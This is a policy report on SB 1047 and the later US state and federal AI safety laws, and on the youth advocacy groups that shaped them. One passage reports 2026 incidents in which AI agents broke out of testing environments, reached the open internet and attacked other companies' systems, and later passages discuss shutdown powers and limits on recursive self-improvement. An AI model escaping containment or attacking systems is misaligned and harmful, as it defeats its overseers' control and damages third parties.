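The bill's history partly supports her doubts. Opponents attacked its liability rules throughout, and Anthropic became more favourable after Wiener softened them. But most other large companies still opposed the softened bill, and Newsom did not mention liability in his veto message. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, had argued that venture capitalists would oppose the bill whatever it contained. If he was right, a milder bill might have met the same resistance in 2024.

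Revanur also believes that the defeat helped Encode later. The campaign gave it a working relationship with Wiener's office, accustomed legislators to the idea of regulating frontier models and got Newsom's attention. Newsom said that the bill had created its own weather system, and after vetoing it he convened the experts whose report shaped SB 53. As an advocate, Revanur has an interest in seeing the defeat this way, but Wiener and Newsom did return to the subject within a year.

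## How far did later state AI safety laws build on SB 1047?

Later state laws kept many of SB 1047's disclosure rules but dropped most of its limits on what developers could do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks. Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 brought back third-party audits. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration also proposed emergency shutdown powers, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown rule.

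### The governor's expert group

Newsom announced the expert group the day he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders included Tino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Li's involvement made it harder for the bill's critics to dismiss the group's recommendations.

The group published a draft in March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group asked legislators to consider requiring companies to disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models, and protecting whistleblowers. It also suggested looking into whether the government needed a system for learning about harmful models.

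The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. It set out principles for legislation without endorsing a bill, and avoided the most divisive parts of SB 1047, such as the shutdown requirement. At the time, Republicans in Congress were proposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, partly to prevent a patchwork of rules. In response, the report argued that well-targeted rules in California could reduce the burden on developers by giving other states a model to follow.

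### What SB 53 gained and lost

In early 2025, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it had no rules on safety frameworks. Wiener added those in July, after the expert report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 mostly lets developers decide how much safety is enough. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for developers' safety frameworks. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply if it describes the framework honestly and follows it. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that the company's precautions fell short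 of reasonable care.

The audit requirement was the biggest loss during the negotiations. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it had been "very central to the bill originally" and that the co-sponsors had to negotiate it away. The experts' draft had suggested outside evaluation, so they were not the obstacle. The law firm Jenner & Block says in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the legislature removed the audits.

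Without audits, the state has few ways to find out whether a company does what its framework promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group, an ally of Encode, wanted to stop Congress from adopting SB 53 as the national standard, so it had a reason to stress the law's faults. But Newsom also said that the law "does a little, not enough".

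The co-sponsors kept a rule on models that a company uses only internally. Developers may use their most capable models for research or coding before the public knows they exist. Revanur said the industry wanted to remove the rule from the bill, and that it survived mainly because Encode negotiated hard. The rule has since become more important because, she said, the most capable models were not available to the public by the time of her 2026 interview.

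Revanur described the rule as a secure channel through which employees can warn the state about internal models. But in the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, the confidential channel is for large developers, which must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Employees and other members of the public can report critical safety incidents through a separate channel. The rule gives the state information it would not otherwise receive, but officials see the company's summary of its own assessment, and outsiders cannot check it.

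### SB 1047 and its successors

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Those training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing power | Publish a safety protocol, be able to shut models down, release no model that poses an unreasonable risk, report incidents within 72 hours, protect employees, contractors and advisers who raise concerns | Every year from 2026 |
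| SB 53, California (2025) | Those training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents within 15 days, protect employees who work on severe risks | None |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Those training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earning more than $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | None |
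| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier developers | Follow the same basic template as in California and New York | Required |

The fines also shrank. For a first violation, SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, a maximum of more than $10 million for any newly trained model it covered. The limit rose to 30% for later violations. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York's law caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but they are easier to impose. Fines under SB 1047 required actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas a company can violate SB 53 by failing to publish its framework or report an incident.

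SB 1047 would also have given officials more information, by letting the attorney general see the auditor's full, unredacted report. Revanur accepts that the newer laws have little direct effect, because many of the companies already published safety plans. She thinks their main benefit is "regulatory capacity", meaning that California and New York now have offices and procedures they could use quickly if the federal government does not act. But she says state offices often lack the expertise and information security to handle sensitive material from AI companies. Encode is therefore trying to influence how the two states staff and enforce their laws.

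### New York follows and Illinois goes further

Revanur believes California's work made Encode's job easier in New York and Illinois. Legislators elsewhere had seen a governor win praise for signing an AI safety law and a legislature withstand the lobbying against it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. SB 1047 may have influenced that vote, but SB 53's passage could not have. The June version of the RAISE Act was also closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million.

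Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that removed the ban on release and cut the fines. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, though New York kept its 72-hour deadline and set up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. California's example probably made it easier for Hochul to sign, but also gave her a milder law to copy. Revanur's interviewer had asked whether a weak SB 53 might lower the standard elsewhere, and it may have done so in New York.

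Illinois supports Revanur's argument better. Its legislature passed SB 315, which requires audits, the day before her interviewer raised the worry about low standards. OpenAI supported the bill, although it had opposed audits during the debate over SB 53. Revanur warned against crediting Encode with this change. She thought pressure from OpenAI's employees had played a part, and that the company had realised its earlier strategy was not working.

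Outside observers agree that California influenced other states. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle and says that New York has already replicated the law. R Street, a free-market think tank that considers these laws misguided, also says in *AI Policy Contagion* that New York followed California. Neither source shows how much Encode contributed to the spread.

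SB 1047 also influenced its successors by showing legislators what to avoid. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill and found that all three would require major developers to publish safety protocols. It concluded that states had moved away from liability and towards transparency partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus around such protocols and notes similar bills in Illinois and Massachusetts.

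### How much credit does Encode deserve?

Encode's role is clearest in California, where it co-sponsored SB 53 and took part in the negotiations. Outside groups rarely have such a formal role in other states, so there is less of an official record. On its website, Encode says it "formally sponsored and helped pass" SB 53 but only "helped pass" the other two laws. Its representatives stood beside Governor Pritzker when he signed the Illinois law. The invitation suggests his office considered Encode a useful supporter, but it doesn't show that Encode shaped the text.

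Seve Christian, now on Encode's staff, worked on SB 53 for Wiener, so the credit for that work belongs to Wiener's office.

Sceptics argue that passing SB 53 was a smaller achievement because it was much weaker than SB 1047. They also argue that it might have passed without Encode, because it required little and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had made legislators more anxious about AI by 2025.

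Revanur told 80,000 Hours that these criticisms were fair and that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". But she argued that the SB 1047 campaign made SB 53 possible, through the coalition of unions and actors it built and the expert group that followed. She also thinks SB 53 was probably the strongest bill Newsom would have signed that year.

Her point about the experts is convincing, since Newsom announced the group together with his veto. Without SB 1047, he would have had less reason to ask for such a report. However, this shows the bill's importance rather than Encode's, because SB 1047 had two other co-sponsors and a determined author, and might have passed the legislature without Encode's help.

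There is less evidence that the old coalition carried over. In its July 2025 press release on SB 53, Encode quotes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two technology founders and the head of AI at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, but no union leader or actor. Union leaders and actors may have helped in private, but Encode chose to present a different set of supporters for the new bill.

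The sceptics' explanation is incomplete too. Legislators across the country could see what the new models could do, yet by July 2026 only three states had passed a frontier AI safety law. Michigan had a similar bill in 2025 but was not among them. Alarm about AI may make a law possible, but somebody still has to draft it, find votes and defend it against corporate lobbying. In California, Encode did some of this work.

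The rule on internal use is probably Encode's best claim to have changed a law. Revanur named a specific provision and said who wanted to remove it, so the claim can be checked, but so far it rests on her own account. Dated drafts and correspondence between Wiener's office, the co-sponsors and the companies could show whether the rule was in danger and who saved it. If Wiener or the governor's office had already insisted on it, Encode's part was smaller than she believes. Confirmation from an opposing lobbyist would be especially persuasive, because opponents have no reason to exaggerate Encode's influence.

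Whether Encode helped laws pass in other states is harder to test. Researchers could compare states with similar bills, recording how much Encode did in each before anyone knew which bills would succeed. If bills tended to stall where Encode was absent, the case for its influence would be stronger, but if they did equally well there, the change in political climate would be the better explanation. However, Encode presumably focuses its effort on states where it expects to win, and a handful of states is too few to separate its influence from that of its allies, the legislators who wrote the bills and the governors.

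On the present evidence, Encode deserves a substantial share of the credit for SB 53, along with its co-sponsors and Wiener. Encode was probably one of several useful supporters in New York and Illinois.

### California reconsiders shutdowns and audits

In 2026 California returned to several ideas from SB 1047. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules within two months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes Newsom's change of position to growing public alarm and notes that he was reviving the "kill switch" from SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

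Both sides of the argument over credit have some support in this history. Newsom changed course after a series of cyberattacks, which no advocacy group had caused. But when he needed proposals quickly, some of the main ones were already familiar from SB 1047. Advocates can prepare a policy years before events make it politically possible, although Newsom's advisers might have thought of shutdown powers and audits without the bill.

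The state had also begun to build a system for auditing AI. The California Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026) describes SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent organisations that assess AI safety. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. In his order, Newsom told agencies to implement both laws faster.

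The recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

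Some of the proposals would restore parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that they would extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom SB 1047 had covered, and to former employees. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under SB 1047.

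Others go well beyond the vetoed bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, but the new plan would let officials order a shutdown if a company refused to act. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that companies could not choose their own. At a Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR had said auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them.

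The plan has a reasonable chance of becoming law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. They see the states as the best hope for quick action, which matters because some people in the field believe recursive self-improvement could begin as early as summer 2027.

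Legislators began even sooner, introducing bills on 7 December, the day they returned to Sacramento:

- **The Keeping Human Control of AI Act.** Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of computing power that five leading AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every three months, and the companies would have to file monthly safety reports that an independent body verifies.
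- **The Assure Act.** This bill would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, as Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also describes plans for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans.

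Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), which drew on the governor's press releases, lists no youth group among the recommendations' supporters. The supporters it names include the legal research group LawAI, the auditing nonprofit AVERI and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53 with Encode. The governor's office chose whom to quote, so Encode may support the recommendations too. Encode fought for audits in 2025, and Revanur has said that even the Illinois law leaves a lot of room for improvement.

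## What have youth groups done in Congress?

Youth groups have had more success in Congress at blocking bills than at passing them. In 2025 Encode helped defeat two attempts to stop states from regulating AI. It also supported a law against sexual deepfakes and claims credit for two small defence measures. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, though members had proposed several.

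### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, and the bill contained no federal rules to replace them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it.

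The Senate took up the bill under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes most provisions unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal money. He then agreed on a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. CalMatters (2025) reported that this version would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted access to $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband.

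Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed removing the ban altogether. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the only vote against came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement.

The vote makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) points out that Cruz himself voted to remove the ban because by then he could no longer save it. Many of the 99 who voted to remove it may have been willing to support another version later.

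### Did a dozen activists defeat the moratorium?

The dozen or so activists whom some people credit with the victory had a great deal of help, though a group that size could have done much of the daily organising. Axios lists governors, state legislators, attorneys general from both parties, conservative pundits, religious groups, labour unions and more than 100 organisations that campaign for consumers and children. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. CalMatters names the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents.

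The governors probably mattered most to Republican senators. Axios' *Senate strikes AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some of those senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws and disliked putting internet grants at risk. Blackburn's state, for example, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from voice cloning.

A few legislators also had unusual power because Republicans had almost no votes to spare on the budget bill. The Senate passed it 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. In the House, where the final vote was 218–214, two Republicans changing sides would have done the same. Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against the bill unless the Senate removed the moratorium, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025). She had voted for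 the bill in May and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

Her case shows how a small group of activists could make a difference. The House bill was more than 1,000 pages long, and someone had to notice the clause, explain it to people who would object and get them to call the right offices. But the activists needed governors and senators who already had reasons to care. Only an account from Blackburn or her staff could establish which of the many objections changed her mind.

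### A second attempt in the defence bill

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption to the annual defence authorisation act. Trump called for a single federal standard. Some Republicans objected again, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the defence bill was not the right place for it. Congress passed the act without the provision, so neither house voted on preemption.

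On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and states with such laws could lose some broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress or a court ruling.

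### How Encode's coalition works

Encode says on its website that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition that defeated these attempts. Revanur was more modest, telling 80,000 Hours that Encode had contributed alongside allies like Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI runs advertisements in legislators' home states, and its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma.

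The partners have little else in common. Revanur said they include conservatives who put the family first and think that society is "gambling away the human spirit", mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions, singers in Nashville and actors in Hollywood. She doubts they would all have found one another without someone to coordinate them, which Billen does through monthly calls.

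Opposition to preemption united these groups. A singer who wanted to keep a law on voice cloning and a mother who wanted rules for chatbots could oppose the same clause without agreeing on what a good AI law would contain. Writing a law together is harder, because the partners have to agree on who must do what, and one may reject a rule that another considers essential.

Revanur says that Encode deals with this partly by deciding in advance what it will not support. When a partner asks for help with a child-safety bill, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, checks whether it would restrict free speech too much. Encode also relies on the trust it has built over what Revanur called its "third preemption rodeo". If a partner objects to a line in a bill, the two sides discuss it on a call, and the partner is often persuaded. This helps the coalition act faster, but some partners may be accepting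 Encode's reading of legal text they have not examined closely.

Revanur said that on the other side, industry groups, trade associations and the White House also disagreed about how much to concede, and so had offered nothing that would tempt any of Encode's partners to leave.

### Deepfakes, nuclear weapons and defence research

Encode lists three other federal results on its website, and its descriptions of them are not always exact.

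Encode says it helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the images are real or generated with AI. It also covers some threats to publish them. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did so. Creating a deepfake without sharing it or threatening to share it is not an offence. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

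Encode was one of the bill's many supporters. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them spoke in its favour. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2, so it would probably have passed without Encode, although advocates may have helped it reach a vote. Ted Cruz was the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, and within a few weeks Encode both supported the bill and fought his plan for a moratorium.

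The digital-rights group EFF warned that people could abuse the act's 48-hour rule to remove lawful material, because platforms would have little time to check a complaint. Encode supported the act anyway, so it evidently thought that protecting victims was worth this risk.

**Nuclear weapons.** Encode says its provision in the defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI "must never compromise nuclear safeguards" and that a launch must always require "positive human action by the President". The act's wording is slightly weaker. It declares that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and names among those safeguards the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires positive human action. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. The Defense Department had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in such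 decisions, but a later administration could drop that policy more easily than it could get a statute repealed.

**Defence research.** Encode says it secured language directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritise research on the reliability, interpretability and hardware security of AI. Its website labels this as part of the defence authorisation act for 2026, but the description refers to the Senate report on the separate bill that funds the military. A committee report explains what its members want but is not law. Agencies usually take such requests seriously because the same committee decides their budgets. Encode does not quote the passage, and committees sometimes only encourage an agency to do something rather than direct it to.

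### The 2026 proposals offered more in return

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Laws on how people use or deploy AI would have remained.

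Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal safety rules. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, including how they dealt with the risks of using their own models internally. They could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new standards, but the bill's text made no distinction between this and preemption.

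The draft could have split Encode's coalition, because many of the laws that musicians and parents cared about concern the use of AI, not its development. The safety groups still opposed it. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum, and ARI had already started an ad campaign in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. Some opponents also believed the preemption would reach further than its wording suggested.

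Revanur had told 80,000 Hours about the strategy behind this resistance. She said Congress might have offered a weak or entirely voluntary framework without state laws in place, but those laws let opponents of preemption refuse any deal that did not go beyond them. Encode wanted a federal law stricter than the one in Illinois, and more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Supporters of preemption still objected to a patchwork of state rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That argument is strongest for laws on the use of AI, which differ a lot and can affect thousands of businesses. It is weaker for the three frontier laws, which are much alike. The June draft overrode the frontier laws and left most laws on the use of AI in place.

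Obernolte and Trahan introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, partly to avoid a patchwork of rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

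### The coalition asks for a federal law

On 16 September 2026 Encode and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's two party leaders. The other organisations included Design It For Us, which is also a youth group, ARI, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Five people also signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

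The letter, published by ARI (2026), cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers. It made three demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should have to audit advanced models.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed.

The signatories called these the least they would accept, and left whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots for other legislation. They limited the letter to frontier AI, which avoided many of the subjects the wider coalition might disagree on. No labour union or musicians' organisation signed. They may not have been asked, but their absence fits Revanur's view that it is easier to unite people against a bill than behind one.

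In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In October, a reported bill by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar appeared far from a deal. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and January, when the new Congress takes office.

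Instead, the next proposals moved towards the coalition's position. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that set a federal minimum. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Senator Adam Schiff then introduced the MONITOR Act.

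Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call “a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable”. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
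|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for some harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

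The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the September letter's demands, since it combines mandatory government standards with testing by people outside the company. It would also let officials require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the letter's demand on state laws but not its demand for binding standards.

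Encode and its allies fought preemption for more than a year and probably helped make it harder to propose. But the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had other reasons to act. Jacobs and Beyer both cited the recent incidents, and Beyer also cited warnings from experts. Their announcement does not mention any advocacy group.

The election also changed the prospects for these bills. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the Democrats' new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed by early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will still need at least four Republican senators, plus Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally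 joined the revised version. Republicans could ask for preemption in return for their votes.

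## Which other youth groups work on AI policy, and whom do they speak for?

The main youth groups besides Encode are Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance, which focus on the products young people use, especially social media and chatbots. They can describe how those products affect young people, but they have not shown that most young people share their views on policy. Two recent projects, a citizens' assembly in Canada and a mock senate in Boston, asked young people for their views more directly, though adults chose the subject in both.

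### Design It For Us

Design It For Us, which signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate alongside Encode, began in March 2023 with a handful of young people and has grown to hundreds of activists. Two co-chairs and a team of organising directors, all aged 18 to 26, lead the coalition. It wants companies to build safer products instead of leaving children and parents to cope with harmful ones.

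The coalition Design It For Us says in *We’re demanding a better online world for everyone* that it led the successful campaigns for Age-Appropriate Design Code laws in Maryland and Vermont. These laws require companies to consider children's interests when they design online services that children are likely to use. The coalition also says it helped get the Kids Online Safety Act and a children's privacy bill through the US Senate in 2024, by 91 votes to 3. The House did not vote on the bills before that Congress ended.

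The coalition's work on AI started with elections. The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024* describes proposals to counter false information online before the presidential election. Since then, the coalition has also opposed federal preemption.

One of its members, Samara Gorton, is a high-school student who also works as a teen advocate for Common Sense Media and helps run chapters of another youth group, the Log Off Movement. In *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, she urges senators to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. Because these groups overlap, adding up their members would count some people several times.

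### Young People's Alliance and a lawsuit over a chatbot

Young People's Alliance, which calls itself a bipartisan, youth-led movement, works on AI and other subjects, such as housing in North Carolina. It has published a framework for "human-like" AI systems, asked its followers to phone Congress about the moratorium, and promoted a joint push by youth and family groups to restrict chatbots.

Encode, Young People's Alliance and Design It For Us filed a joint amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The case suited all three groups because they could object to the chatbot's design without agreeing about catastrophic risk.

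A platform published in October 2026 combines the two kinds of concern. Gold (2026), in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, lists its four main demands:

- Prevent catastrophic risk.
- Let states pass their own AI laws.
- Protect people against digital fakes.
- Design AI to help and protect its users.

The first two demands match Encode's recent work, and the last is close to the founding idea of Design It For Us. A group can make all four demands, but it will have to decide which to give up when a legislator offers only some of them.

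### Research groups and adult-run institutes

Some organisations study young people's views or help others hear them. The Center for Youth and AI says in *Bridging AI policy and youth concerns* that it wants to become the leading research organisation on what young people think about AI. It compares AI to climate change, where an earlier generation ignored a scientist's warning to Congress.

Other groups work on behalf of young people but are not led by them. Common Sense Media opened a Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test AI products that children use. Common Sense Media (2026) presents it as an independent testing organisation, so "youth" in its name refers to the people it aims to protect.

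Youth Infusion's *24 Youth Tech Organizations to Watch* describes the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, a $1.9 million fund that supports groups led by young people or by several generations together.

### A lottery for young Canadians

Researchers at McGill University and Simon Fraser University ran Gen(Z)AI over seven months to ask people aged 17 to 23 what they wanted from AI policy. About 100 people attended its forums in four cities between November 2025 and March 2026. In *Gen(Z)AI*, Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues (2026) describe how the project worked.

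The organisers advertised across the country, then chose participants by a lottery designed to reflect Canada's regions, languages and population. This avoids the main weakness of an advocacy group, whose members join because they already agree with it. Some self-selection remains, since people had to respond to the advertisement and give up three days.

The forums covered chatbots in Toronto, the reliability of information in Montreal, data privacy in Vancouver and age checks in Halifax. All the participants first spent a day online hearing from experts and asking questions. Each city's participants then met for two days. In groups of five to seven, they discussed their experiences, listed the values and problems that mattered to them and drafted one or two recommendations for each problem. They voted on one another's drafts, and the whole forum revised the results. A recommendation needed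 at least 90% support to pass.

That is a demanding threshold, but the participant lists show only 23 to 27 people in each city. Some 20 people in Toronto therefore agreed on the chatbot recommendations, not all 100 participants. To reach more people, the organisers put the recommendations on a website where thousands of young Canadians could rank them, object to them or suggest changes.

The four forums produced 17 recommendations, including these:

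- **Chatbots.** Users should be able to choose how responsive and conversational a chatbot is. Companies should regularly send users' reports of problems to an independent body that can enforce the rules.
- **Information.** Platforms should label AI-generated content and let people hide it. People should own the copyright in their own features and likeness.
- **Privacy.** Every AI system should protect privacy by default, and companies should use data only for purposes that users have agreed to.
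- **Age checks.** The government should set up an age-verification system for generative AI that uses anonymous digital tokens. Companies should keep the data from age checks only for a limited time.

Several participants in Vancouver said they had given up on data privacy as early as age 14. In Toronto, participants described relying on chatbots in ways they had not chosen and found hard to stop. They still wanted to improve chatbots rather than get rid of them, according to the report on that forum by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025).

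The organisers influenced the results by choosing the subjects and speakers. None of the experts they list worked for an AI company or a social media platform. One of the four at the Toronto forum was Meetali Jain, whose organisation, Tech Justice Law, represents Megan Garcia. Participants might well have reached the same conclusions after hearing from a company, but they would have had to answer its objections first.

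No forum was devoted to catastrophic risk. Hayes and colleagues argue that its dominance in debates about AI safety has drawn policymakers towards "speculative futures" and away from systems already in use. The lack of recommendations on bioweapons or loss of control is therefore weak evidence of what young Canadians think of those dangers. The Toronto forum did ask for a new government body to enforce AI safety standards, evaluate systems and audit algorithms, which is similar to what Encode wants for frontier models.

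When the report came out in April 2026, Canada had no binding law on AI systems or online platforms, because two bills had died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Hayes and colleagues recommend reviving the online harms bill and extending it to chatbots. The old version covered services where people talk to one another, so it would not have applied to chatbots.

### Ninety-eight student senators

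In July 2026, 98 high-school students from all 50 US states spent three days in Boston writing rules for AI in schools. They met in a replica of the Senate chamber. The hosts were the education nonprofit Day of AI, MIT's RAISE programme, the Edward M. Kennedy Institute and AASA, an association of school superintendents.

The students had a gap in school AI policy to fill. Langreo (2026), in *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here’s What It Includes*, cites a representative survey of 693 US teachers, principals and district leaders from autumn 2025, in which most said that their school or district had no policy on generative AI or that they did not know of one.

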